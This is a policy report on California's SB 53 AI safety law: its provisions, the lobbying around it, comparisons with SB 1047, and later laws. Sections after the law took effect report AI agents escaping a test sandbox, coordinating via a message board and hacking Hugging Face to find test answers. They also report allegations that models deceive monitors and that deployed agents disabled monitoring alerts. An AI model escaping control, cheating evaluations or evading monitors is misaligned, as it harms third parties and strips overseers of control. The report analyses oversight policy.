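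The law will be slower to adapt because the final text dropped the Attorney General's power to update its definitions. The July text would have let the Attorney General redefine "large developer" every year, though only to cover well-resourced companies at the frontier. Now the Department of Technology must send recommendations to the legislature by 1 January 2027 and annually after that, and any change needs a new bill. CalChamber had objected that the Attorney General should not have "unfettered or unchecked authority" to decide whom the law covered. That is a reasonable argument about democratic control, but it was hard to reconcile with the chamber's other complaint, that a fixed compute threshold would soon be obsolete.

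The September text also overrides any local rule adopted since 1 January 2025 on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, so developers have one set of such rules to follow within California.

It is unclear who asked for each of these changes. San Francisco Public Press' *California's new AI safety law created the illusion of whistleblower protections* reports that Wiener told a reporter soon after the bill passed that he could not recall the details of the late amendments, and that his office declined to name the people and organisations involved. Legislative officials gave the news organisation an archive of letters but no records of direct communication with the senator. Newsom's staff probably helped to shape the changes. *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), published by the governor's office, quotes Wiener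 thanking Newsom for "working with us to refine the legislation". If the administration helped to write the final text, Newsom's signature was much less surprising than his veto of SB 1047.

### Which recommendations survived

The Working Group's three leaders said in the same release that the law "moves us towards" the principles of their report. That was fair, because the law adopted some of their recommendations and dropped or weakened others.

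The law follows the group's recommendations on public disclosure and incident reporting most closely. Developers must report incidents and members of the public may, which is the mixed system the group had proposed. The law also follows the group's advice to concentrate on "marginal risk", meaning danger beyond what society already accepts from older technology such as search engines. It excludes harm from information that is publicly available in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model, so a textbook would count as such a source but a rival's chatbot would not.

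The law adopted part of the group's advice on whistleblowers. Employees in certain jobs can now report a serious danger even if the company has broken no law, but the group had not suggested limiting this by job. The law also lets the state reconsider the law's definitions every year, though the legislature may ignore the advice it receives.

The most important omission is a requirement for independent verification. A large developer must describe its approach to using outside evaluators and say how far they were involved in testing a model, but it could truthfully report that it had used none. The law also goes against the group's warning about judging developers by size. Wiener wanted a revenue test to spare startups, and it does, but it also leaves a small company with a dangerous model under much lighter rules. The July text required developers to explain why they decided to release each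 model, as the group wanted, but the signed text does not.

### What the signed law requires

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained or started to train a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. The total includes the original training and any later fine-tuning by the developer. A company that lightly modifies another developer's large model does not become a frontier developer, because it must have used that much computing itself. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with companies under common ownership, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

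A large developer must write a frontier AI framework and publish it on its website. In it, the company must explain how it decides whether a model is dangerous, what it does about the danger, how it protects unreleased weights from theft, how it responds to incidents, and how it manages risks from models that only its own staff use. The law does not prescribe any of these answers, so a company could set a very high threshold for danger and still comply, as long as it published the threshold.

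The developer must then follow its own framework and can be fined if it doesn't, which turns a voluntary promise into a legal duty. But the developer can also change the framework without needing approval from any state official. It must review the framework every year, and if it makes a significant change, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

**Transparency reports.** Every frontier developer must publish a report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. Smaller developers have to include little beyond basic product details, such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the role of outside evaluators. They can put all this in the "system card" or "model card", the technical document that most of them already publish with a new model.

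**Internal use.** The most capable model in the world at a given time may be one its developer has not released. A large developer must therefore send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risks from using its models internally. Summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer proposes. They are confidential and exempt from public records requests.

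**Critical safety incidents.** Developers of any size must report four kinds of incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them:

- access to a model's weights, or changes to or theft of them, without authorisation, resulting in death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
- loss of control of a model, causing death or injury;
- a model deceiving its developer in order to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

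Deception by a model is the only kind of incident that can be reportable before anyone is harmed. Wiener's office gave the example of a model that lies during routine testing about how well its safeguards work. Deception does not count if it happens in a test designed to provoke it, which excludes most of the well-known laboratory examples.

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell the police or another suitable authority, but only if the event already qualifies as a critical safety incident. If a thief copied the weights of a model that could help build a weapon, and nobody had yet been hurt, the developer would apparently not have to report it under either deadline. The committee staff's example of a 24-hour report was a company discovering that its model had helped develop a bioweapon, but this is also hard to fit into the final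 definitions unless the weapon has already done some harm.

The Office of Emergency Services must send the legislature and the governor an anonymized summary of incidents every year from 2027. It can also accept compliance with a federal reporting rule instead of the state's, if the federal rule is at least as strict.

The law protects whistleblowers who are "covered employees", meaning employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can go to the Attorney General, a federal authority or a suitable manager if they reasonably believe that the company has broken the law or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and give monthly updates to anyone who reports through it.

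These protections are real for the people they cover, though San Francisco Public Press called them an illusion. If a covered employee shows that speaking up contributed to a dismissal, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway, and an employee who wins can recover legal fees. But the protections cover few people. An outside tester hired to find dangerous abilities is certainly not covered, and an engineer who trains models and notices something alarming may not be either. The engineer could still use California's general whistleblower law to report a breach of SB 53, but generally not to report a danger that broke no rule.

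SB 53 prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, except for statements made in good faith and on reasonable grounds. Developers may redact trade secrets and sensitive security information from the documents they publish, but must explain the redactions as far as they safely can and keep the unredacted versions for five years. Unlike SB 1047, SB 53 does not entitle the Attorney General to request the unredacted versions, so the office would have to rely on its general investigative powers.

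Only the Attorney General can sue for the $1 million penalties, which apply only to large frontier developers. A smaller frontier developer that fails to report an incident breaks the law but does not face these penalties.

### The two bills compared

| Subject | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (signed) |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Models above 10^26 operations and $100 million in training cost, and costly fine-tuned versions | Models above 10^26 operations, with the main duties limited to developers with revenue above $500 million |
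| Harm addressed | Mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage for some categories | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, from one incident |
| Before training | Safety protocol, strong cybersecurity and the ability to shut the model down | No separate duties for a training run |
| Before release | Testing and reasonable safeguards, with no release if the risk was unreasonable | A transparency report, with no ban on release |
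| Audits | Independent, every year from 2026 | None |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger |
| Regulator | Attorney General, Government Operations Agency and Board of Frontier Models | Attorney General and Office of Emergency Services, with advice from the Department of Technology |
| Liability for harm | The Attorney General could seek compensation and punitive damages | No new liability |
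| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of training compute, then 30% | $1 million per violation |
| Cloud companies | Had to identify customers training very large models | No duties |

SB 53's maximum penalties are lower than SB 1047's. For a training run that cost just over $100 million, SB 1047 would have allowed fines of up to about $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one. SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation, so the Attorney General would need to prove ten violations, each deserving the maximum, to match SB 1047's maximum fine for a first violation. SB 1047's maximums would also have risen with the cost of training, to $100 million and $300 million for a $1 billion run. SB 53's cap would still be $1 million, which is about a sixth of 1% of a year's revenue for a developer that takes in $600 million.

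SB 53 allows fines against developers even when nobody is in danger, whereas SB 1047's fines for developers required harm or an imminent threat. Under SB 53, a large developer that never publishes its safety plan could owe up to $1 million. The law also punishes companies that break their commitments.

Liability is probably a bigger difference than the fines. Wiener's office said that SB 53 "does not impose any new liability for harms caused by AI systems". The act leaves existing duties in place, so victims can still sue under ordinary negligence law, and a company's published framework might be useful evidence. But the act gave the Attorney General no new right to seek damages after a catastrophe.

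### Who changed position

Anthropic's position shifted the most. It had stopped short of endorsing SB 1047 in 2024 and was not among SB 53's registered supporters in July 2025, but it had endorsed SB 53 by the September hearing. In its letter, it contrasted disclosure with the "prescriptive technical mandates that plagued last year's efforts". It preferred a federal law, but wrote that AI would keep advancing whether or not Washington had agreed on one.

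Anthropic also acknowledged that SB 53 would write into law what it and several competitors were already doing. The company therefore took on few new burdens by endorsing the bill. It argued that the law was still worth having because growing competition might tempt companies to cut back on testing and disclosure, and a legal duty would stop any of them from gaining an advantage that way. The argument is sound for disclosure but weaker for testing, because a company can lower its own standards if it publishes the change and a justification.

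OpenAI, Google and Meta do not appear on the committee's July or September lists of supporters and opponents, but Google and Meta belonged to the Computer & Communications Industry Association, one of the trade groups seeking changes. In August, OpenAI wrote to Newsom asking California to treat developers as compliant if they had signed the European Union's code of practice for AI models or a safety agreement with a federal agency. The signed law allows something similar only for incident reports, and only where a federal standard is at least as strict as California's. OpenAI and Meta commented favourably on the bill after Newsom signed it.

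The money that attracted the most attention that summer was for elections. In late August, Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch Leading the Future, a political committee with more than $100 million in commitments, to support candidates who favoured light regulation of AI. Meta announced its own committee, which planned to spend tens of millions of dollars on California races. These committees were preparing for the 2026 elections, so their funds don't measure what the industry spent against SB 53. But legislators learned of them about two weeks before voting on the bill, and could reasonably have wondered whether supporting it would bring a well-funded opponent.

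The trade associations shifted less than Anthropic did. CalChamber, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet kept a position of "oppose unless amended", meaning they would drop their opposition if they got certain changes. In September they thanked Wiener for his amendments and asked for more. The number of outright opponents on the committee's lists rose from two in July to five in September. The staff cautioned that some groups might not have had time to respond to the latest text, so the lists may overstate the opposition to the final bill.

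Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group that opposed SB 53, seems to have been arguing partly against the previous year's bill. In July it objected to SB 53's "arbitrary $100,000,000 compute cost threshold", but SB 1047 was the bill that contained that threshold, and SB 53 had none like it.

The list of registered supporters grew from 40 entries to 56, although Encode accounts for three entries in each version. Unions representing ironworkers and service workers were on the list in July, and the California Federation of Labor Unions had joined by September. Many of the other new supporters were parents' and children's groups, such as Mothers Against Media Addiction and ParentsTogether Action. SB 53 contains nothing specifically about children, so these groups may have cared more about the precedent of regulating AI companies than about catastrophic risk. The University of California,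 which the bill names as the preferred home for CalCompute, also supported it.

### Whether industry got what it wanted

Critics of the law can make a good case by comparing the trade groups' July letter with the signed text. The September amendments granted the groups' requests to Wiener to merge overlapping definitions of danger, exclude publicly available information, and stop counting a "scheme, or course of conduct" as a single catastrophe. As the groups had also asked, the amendments required less detail in the published protocols, let developers use their existing model cards with only "a high-level summary of evaluations", and dropped the Attorney General's proposed power to redefine the law's scope.

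Wiener conceded more on contractors than the groups had asked for. They disliked calling contractors "employees" because they feared it would create confusion elsewhere in employment law. They suggested a new term, "covered person", that would include both employees and contractors. The amendments adopted a similar term, "covered employee", but left contractors out.

But the groups did not get everything they asked for. They wanted the law to regulate models by risk instead of developer size, but it still uses revenue. They asked for 60 days to correct violations, but the law does not include even the 30 days that the committee had offered in July for minor ones. They also wanted a clear statement that developers are not responsible for models that other companies have substantially modified, and were still asking for it in September. Their July letter cannot explain the removal of the audit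 requirement, because they wrote it before the committee added that requirement.

The sponsors never presented SB 53 as a heavy burden. In July the Secure AI Project and its allies described the bill's demands as "minimal compared to what companies are already voluntarily doing". They argued that AI companies were managing grave risks without any duty to tell the public how, or to report it when something went wrong. On this view, the law's purpose was to make good practice compulsory and visible, so the fact that companies could accept it was no objection. The project's letter supported a version of the bill that did not yet require audits, so the later removal of the audit requirement cut a provision that one of the sponsors had been willing to do without.

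Economic Security California Action had a different reason to be pleased. CalCompute had survived a veto and a year of amendments, although it still had no funding. In the group's *California Assembly Passes SB 53* (2025), Teri Olle put access to computing power ahead of the safety rules. Its parent organisation, Economic Security Project, did the same in *Governor Newsom Signs SB 53* (2025).

Wiener's office added that the law went further than any other in some respects. It requires companies to disclose their safety plans publicly, while the European Union requires them to disclose the plans only privately, to a government agency. His office also described the duty to report dangerous deception by AI systems as the first in the world.

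The sponsors' argument is convincing for companies that want to behave well and fear that competitors will not, but less so for a company that deliberately writes a vague framework. The July text guarded against vagueness by requiring "specific detail" and by requiring auditors to point out anything too unclear to check. The September amendments removed both requirements, so the Attorney General may struggle to prove that a company has violated a vague framework.

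## What SB 53 has done since it took effect

The first public dispute over whether a developer had followed its own safety framework arose within six weeks of SB 53 taking effect and centered on unclear wording. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, without safeguards that the framework required. OpenAI denied this.

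### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI's safety plan, the Preparedness Framework, sets a threshold for high cybersecurity risk, which GPT-5.3-Codex had reached. According to Fortune (2026), models above the threshold need special safeguards against going rogue, for example by deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put those safeguards in place before releasing the model.

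OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. The company said a model needs the extra safeguards only if it combines high cybersecurity risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify it in the safety report for GPT-5.3-Codex. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have settled any doubt before releasing the model.

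SB 53 lets a developer change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons for the change. OpenAI probably complied if the safety report only explained what the framework already meant. But if the report added a condition, OpenAI changed its rule in a document about one model instead of in the framework itself. A court would have to interpret OpenAI's own text to decide which had happened, and SB 53 does not specify whether to resolve ambiguities for or against the developer that wrote it.

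The complaint shows one change the law has made. A developer that broke its own safety plan used to risk mainly bad publicity, but now it also risks a fine. The Attorney General's office told Fortune that it was "committed to enforcing the laws of our state" but would not confirm or deny that it was investigating OpenAI, so outsiders cannot tell whether it rejected the complaint, is still considering it or never took it up.

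Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the alleged breach especially embarrassing because of "how low the floor SB 53 sets is". He said a company can choose its own plan and change it, as long as it follows the plan and tells the truth about it. But this freedom also lets other companies easily avoid similar complaints by promising less.

### Frameworks and earlier voluntary policies

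A published framework is weak evidence that SB 53 changed a developer's conduct, since OpenAI and Anthropic both had safety policies before 2026. Better evidence would be a company adopting its first policy because of the law, adding a commitment to an existing policy, or keeping a commitment it wanted to drop. Outsiders can rarely detect the last of these, because companies don't usually disclose which commitments they wanted to drop.

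In November the Carnegie Endowment published *Trust but Verify* (2026), a review by Scott Singer and colleagues of SB 53 and how to carry it out. The review presents the law mainly as a way to produce evidence for later policies. It treats several basic questions as open, including which companies the law should cover, how much detail a framework needs and how officials should sort the information they receive about incidents. It adds that California will have to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models and make sure the government receives enough information on serious incidents.

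Some of the review's contributors have close ties to the policy or the industry. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who helped lead Newsom's Working Group, now works at Anthropic. Another writer has joined the state's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports, and two have joined Coefficient Giving, the grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy. Dean Ball, who opposed SB 1047 and served on the review's advisory group, has moved to OpenAI. They know the subject well, but their review doesn't replace an outside audit. Because the review is broadly favourable to SB 53, the doubts it raises about incident reporting are more credible than its praise.

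SB 53 requires no audits, and no state agency routinely compares a company's framework with what the company does. The review says the "trust but verify" approach lets government bodies verify what companies claim, but that describes the Working Group's principle better than the law.

### Reports to the state

Developers send their incident reports and summaries of risks from internal use to the Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES, *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*). The public cannot obtain either through a records request, so it will have to rely on the office's annual summaries of incidents, due from 1 January 2027. These will combine information from different reports (McGuireWoods, 2025) and must leave out anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity, public safety or national security (statute text, CounselStack).

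Until the first summary appears, outsiders cannot tell how many incidents developers have reported, if any. Even then they may not learn much, because few companies train models this large, and a description detailed enough to be useful to other developers might also identify the company. A low count could mean either that little went wrong or that the law's definitions excluded most of what did.

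### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of two models, one of them unreleased, in an environment that was supposed to be isolated from the internet. The test used AI agents, programs in which a model carries out a series of actions on its own. Some of the agents got out onto the internet and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models, apparently to find the answers to the test.

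Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported that about 1,200 agents found a message board and used it to communicate, and that 700 of them joined the attack. The attack lasted about two and a half days, according to the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that the California Attorney General's Office filed to open the state's later lawsuit against OpenAI. KQED reported that Hugging Face had counted more than 17,000 automated actions. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without naming OpenAI as the source, and OpenAI announced five days later that its models were responsible.

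Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. The table applies the law's four definitions of a critical safety incident.

| Kind of incident | What the law requires | The Hugging Face attack |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or changes to or theft of them | Death or bodily injury as a result | No reported injury |
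| Harm from a catastrophic risk | A single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage | No reported harm on this scale |
| Loss of control of a model | Death or bodily injury as a result | OpenAI lost control, but nobody reported an injury |
| Deception of the developer by a model | Deception used to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke it, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Open to argument |

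The attack was the kind of event SB 53 was written to address, except in scale. The law's definition of catastrophic risk covers cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user", according to the text in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025). OpenAI's agents did both but caused far less harm than the definition requires.

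The loss-of-control definition failed for a similar reason. Hundreds of agents had escaped their developer's control and attacked another company, but the developer would have had to report the incident only if it had killed or injured someone.

### Whether the deception clause applied

The deception clause is the only one that can apply before anyone is hurt, but Davis Wright Tremaine left it out of its summary of the law. The state would have needed to show several things to apply the clause to the Hugging Face attack.

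The clause applies only if the agents deceived OpenAI in a way that got round its controls or monitoring. Breaking out of a test environment does not necessarily involve deception. Using an unapproved message board looks more like concealment, but the state would need evidence that the agents were hiding their messages from OpenAI. Stealing the answers to a test could mislead OpenAI about what its models can do, but that alone would not be enough.

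The clause also excludes deception in a test designed to provoke it. That exclusion probably would not apply here, because OpenAI's test measured hacking ability and nothing suggests that OpenAI designed it to see whether models would deceive their developer. OpenAI might answer that any hacking test prompts a model to get past barriers.

Finally, the deception would have to show a material increase in catastrophic risk. The state could argue that agents able to organise a real attack on one company might do much greater damage to a hospital network or a power grid. OpenAI could reply that a break-in at a company that hosts software is weak evidence about the chance of 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage.

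The Institute for Law & AI concluded that it was "far from clear" whether incident reporting laws covered the attack. Snow was more definite, but he spoke less than three weeks after OpenAI's announcement, and his view does not bind a court. But the state has since alleged in its November lawsuit that OpenAI's models "conceal and attempt to deceive monitors about their misbehavior", according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). If the state could prove that they did so in July, OpenAI would find it harder to argue that the clause did not apply.

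A later discovery may fit the clause better. According to the lawsuit, OpenAI reported in October that agents it had deployed internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. Because those agents were in use and not being tested, the exclusion would be less of an obstacle. The state would still have to prove both the deception and the increased risk.

### Whether OpenAI reported it

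If Snow was right, OpenAI did not have to report the Hugging Face attack to the state. It may have sent a report anyway, and the law's confidentiality rules could have kept that report from the public. The public learned about the attack from Hugging Face, OpenAI's own announcements and outside investigators. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* adds that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts days later, and that none of these events triggered the law.

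OpenAI's openness about the attack is therefore not evidence that SB 53 works. Hugging Face had already published its account of the break-in, so OpenAI could hardly have kept it secret, although it could have been slower to accept responsibility. A reporting law is most useful when the victim doesn't know who attacked it or when there is no victim, and in those cases the state would have had to rely on OpenAI to report the incident voluntarily.

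The Institute for Law & AI argues that governments need incident reports because companies know much more about their systems than officials do, and because real incidents could help settle disagreements about the risks. By that reasoning, near misses are especially valuable because they provide this information without anyone dying, but three of SB 53's four definitions of a reportable incident exclude them.

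Wiener said it was a mistake that the law did not cover the attack, according to Pho's (2026) Mission Local article, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. OpenAI also asked California to strengthen the law, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. In August it proposed adding a duty for developers to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could breach another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. It also asked for stronger cybersecurity rules to stop models from getting round a developer's own controls.

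### The Attorney General's lawsuit

The state's strongest response so far has relied on older laws. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation into the attack and subpoenaed OpenAI. On 30 September, Cheng (2026) quoted him as saying his team was "looking very closely" at both OpenAI and Anthropic. Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November.

The suit makes two claims, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. The first is that OpenAI violated California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The second is that OpenAI's testing was a public nuisance, meaning it harmed or endangered a considerable number of people. Neither claim directly seeks penalties under SB 53, though a breach of SB 53 could in principle count as an unlawful practice under the Unfair Competition Law. No court has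 ruled on the allegations.

Some of the allegations nevertheless resemble violations of SB 53. The complaint alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and "failed to comply with its own internal policies". SB 53 prohibits materially false statements about catastrophic risk and requires large developers to follow their published frameworks. Both rules apply even if no one died. If the policies OpenAI allegedly ignored were part of its published framework, the state could seek penalties under SB 53 for the events in July, even though the reporting rule did not cover them. But many internal policies are not in a published framework, and a false statement about ordinary security might not concern catastrophic risk.

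Bonta is using older laws to ask a judge to order changes to OpenAI's business and make it give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, whereas SB 53 provides only for civil penalties. The older laws' penalties are smaller, at $2,500 per violation for each defendant. With two named defendants, the state would need to prove 200 violations to reach the $1 million that SB 53 allows for a single serious violation. However, a court might find many violations if it counted each person who relied on a misleading statement separately.

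The complaint also shows how much the reporting rule may have missed. OpenAI admitted to the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* quotes Bonta describing the attack as "only one of 80 known incidents", though IBTimes UK points out that these were cases OpenAI had reported itself, not confirmed cyberattacks. Some may have been minor, but the loss-of-control definition did not require OpenAI to report any of them unless they injured someone. The company might have mentioned some in its confidential summaries on internal use, but only if it had assessed them as part of a catastrophic risk.

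Bonta's office has also had trouble getting more information. The complaint accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with blog posts, other public material and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI disputes that it has been uncooperative. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and worked constructively with the Attorney General. He added that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI company had found.

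The suit went against the state's short-term financial interest, which had probably influenced Newsom's veto of SB 1047. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reported that AI-related investment had helped turn a multibillion-dollar deficit into a surplus, and that OpenAI and Anthropic accounted for half of that investment. Bonta is elected separately from the governor and does not write the state's budget. His decision to sue suggests that the state can act against the industry after a public failure even while depending on it economically, but it is poor evidence of what a governor would sign before such a failure.

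### What SB 1047 might have added

Any comparison with SB 1047 is inference, because the bill never took effect and OpenAI might have tested its models differently if it had. It also assumes that the models in the test cost enough to train to count as covered models.

SB 1047's incident reporting rule is the provision most likely to have made a difference. It required a report within 72 hours if a model acted unprompted, or the controls around it critically failed, and the event demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. There is a good case that the Hugging Face attack met that test. OpenAI could still have argued that the agents' conduct had not made a mass-casualty event or $500 million of damage more likely. The 72 hours would also have begun only when OpenAI learned of the attack or had enough information to suspect it, and OpenAI says it learned of the attack from Hugging Face.

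SB 1047's ban on using or releasing unreasonably risky models probably would not have helped, because it exempted training and evaluation, and OpenAI's agents were taking part in an evaluation. The bill's cybersecurity requirement was also a poor fit, because it was mainly meant to keep intruders away from a model, and in this case the models broke out. The bill would also have required OpenAI to be able to shut the models down, but that ability is of little use to a company that does not know it has lost control.

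The duty to take reasonable care might have mattered through the written safety protocol, in which OpenAI would have had to plan how to test dangerous models. A court could also have compared OpenAI's precautions with those of other developers. Since Anthropic and Meta had similar breakouts, OpenAI could have argued that it met the industry's usual standard, and the state could have answered that the whole industry had been careless.

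An auditor under SB 1047 could have found the weakness earlier. But the first yearly audit might not have finished before July, and an auditor working from the protocol could have missed a technical flaw in a test environment. Afterwards, the audit report and the unredacted protocol would have given Bonta's office a better starting point than the documents it says OpenAI supplied.

SB 1047 would also have allowed larger fines than SB 53 or the laws Bonta used. The break-in might have qualified as property damage or theft, and a first violation could then have brought a fine of at least $10 million for a model trained above the bill's cost threshold. The state would still have had to prove that OpenAI had breached one of its duties. The bill allowed fines before any harm only if the threat was imminent, and the Attorney General could not have shown that without knowing that agents were escaping.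 According to the complaint, OpenAI itself had ignored or missed the signs for weeks.

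## Which abandoned provisions returned in later laws

Between SB 1047 and SB 53, supporters of AI safety legislation gave up independent audits, a dedicated regulator, a requirement that developers be able to shut their models down, large fines and new liability for harm. By December 2026, two other states had enacted versions of some of these provisions, and Newsom was asking California's legislature for mandatory audits and a shutdown power stronger than any in SB 1047, which he had vetoed.

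| Lost provision | Where it had reappeared by December 2026 | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Illinois SB 315 | Law, compulsory from 2028 |
| Independent audits | California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Law, but frontier developers need not be audited |
| Dedicated regulator | New York's RAISE Act | Law, in effect from January 2027 |
| Larger penalties | New York's RAISE Act | Up to $3 million for repeat violations |
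| Shutdown capability | California's November 2026 recommendations | Not law |
| Ban on unreasonably risky releases | New York's bill of June 2025 | Signed, but removed by the agreed amendments before taking effect |
| New liability for catastrophic harm | None of these laws | – |

### New York's RAISE Act

Assemblymember Alex Bores and State Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in March 2025, four months before Wiener added the transparency duties to SB 53. The version that the legislature passed in June was closer to SB 1047 than to SB 53. It would have banned developers from releasing a frontier model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", and it classed developers as large if they had spent more than $100 million on computing. The maximum fines were $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones,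 the same amounts SB 1047 would have allowed for a model that cost $100 million to train.

Governor Kathy Hochul used nearly all the time she had to decide on the bill, while technology companies lobbied against it. By then Newsom had signed SB 53, and Hochul proposed replacing almost all of the New York bill with text modelled on it. The legislators resisted but eventually agreed to use California's law as the base while keeping several stricter provisions. Hochul signed the original bill on 19 December 2025, on condition that the legislature change it through "chapter amendments", a New York procedure for revising a bill the governor has just signed.

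The amendments to New York's law removed the ban on risky releases and replaced the spending test with SB 53's $500 million revenue threshold. They also cut the maximum fines to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. But New York will give developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. It will also require them to describe their safety measures "in detail", a requirement similar to one that Wiener removed from SB 53 in September 2025.

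New York also created the nearest equivalent to SB 1047's abandoned Frontier Model Division. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will oversee compliance, receive incident reports and publish annual reports from 2028. Large developers must file statements with it and pay a share of its costs. California has no such body. In January, the Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) assessed a proposed ballot measure for an independent commission to regulate frontier AI companies, but the AI auditing laws Newsom signed that year gave the work to an existing agency.

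The Hugging Face attack in July 2026 showed that SB 53 leaves doubt about whether a developer must report an attack that injures nobody. New York's law has a shorter reporting deadline, but it covers the same four kinds of incident, so it would leave the same doubt.

In May 2026 the Governor of California (2026) claimed that other states had replicated SB 53 in their own laws. New York's thresholds and definitions support that claim, but SB 53 also gave Hochul a ready-made alternative to a stricter bill. New York's additions to SB 53 came from legislators who had already passed the stricter bill and could use it to bargain. OpenAI and Anthropic supported New York's final law.

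### Compulsory audits in Illinois

Illinois adopted the independent audit requirement that California's Assembly had briefly added to SB 53 before Wiener dropped it. Illinois's SB 315, which became law in July 2026, requires large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028. SB 1047 would have required audits from 2026, and the clause dropped from SB 53 would have required them from 2030.

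CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) described the Illinois and New York laws as similar to SB 53, so California's law probably served as a template in Illinois too. But SB 53 cannot explain the audits, because the signed version contains none. The Hugging Face attack is also an unlikely cause, because Illinois legislators normally finish their regular session by the end of May and Hugging Face disclosed the attack in mid-July.

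### California's two tiers of auditors

California regulated AI auditors before it required frontier developers to hire them. On 9 September 2026, Newsom signed SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, and AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan. The laws create a mandatory register of AI auditors and a voluntary higher credential, according to a law-firm summary republished on Mondaq.

AB 1405 covers the compulsory tier. From 2029, auditors must register with the Government Operations Agency before selling audits of whether an AI system's internal controls comply with California law. They may not review their own earlier work or have a financial interest that would reasonably be expected to affect their judgement. They also may not assign anyone to an audit who was responsible for its subject at the client company in the previous 12 months. Each report must describe whether the company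 followed its own safety standards, which nobody routinely checks under SB 53.

SB 813 creates the voluntary tier. An auditor that shows expertise in assessing AI risks can become an "independent verification organisation". It must then report every year on its methods and on any funding that might affect its independence.

SB 813 also gives developers a reason to pay for a voluntary audit. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI model, the fact that the developer had an audit under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case. The summary on Mondaq describes this as possible protection for the developer but notes that the exact meaning is unclear. SB 1047 would similarly have treated a developer's precautions as evidence for a court to weigh.

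But SB 1047 would also have created new grounds for the state to sue, whereas SB 813's incentive depends on how much developers already fear lawsuits under existing laws. That incentive may be weakest for the developer that most needs an audit, since a report listing serious faults could help a plaintiff if the developer failed to fix them.

The governor's office called these the nation's first standards for independent AI audits, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. In another article on Mondaq, the law firm WilmerHale counted California as the third state with a law on independent verification, after Connecticut and Virginia. The claims may refer to different things, because registering every auditor differs from recognising a few approved ones.

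The two California laws came more from a separate local effort than from the incidents of 2026. Both bills were introduced in February 2025. Bauer-Kahan, who wrote one of them, also chaired the Assembly privacy committee when it added yearly audits to SB 53 that July. In 2026 she was still making the committee's argument that companies should not "grade [their] own homework", though CBS News reported her wording slightly differently. The Hugging Face attack did not produce the bills, but it may have made it easier for Newsom to sign them.

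California's SB 1119, enacted that September, requires operators of companion chatbots, which are designed for continuing personal conversation, to have independent child safety audits. It also lets a child who suffers actual harm from a violation, or the child's parent, sue the operator. Legislators were therefore willing to impose audits and liability on AI companies to protect children, but SB 53 still imposed neither on developers of frontier models.

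### Executive Order N-9-26

Nine days after signing the auditor laws, Newsom issued Executive Order N-9-26, which brought some of their deadlines forward by about a year. The Government Operations Agency must now publish the criteria for independent verification organisations by 1 May 2027. The order also requires the agency to work with outside experts on recommendations, due by 16 November 2026, for stronger laws.

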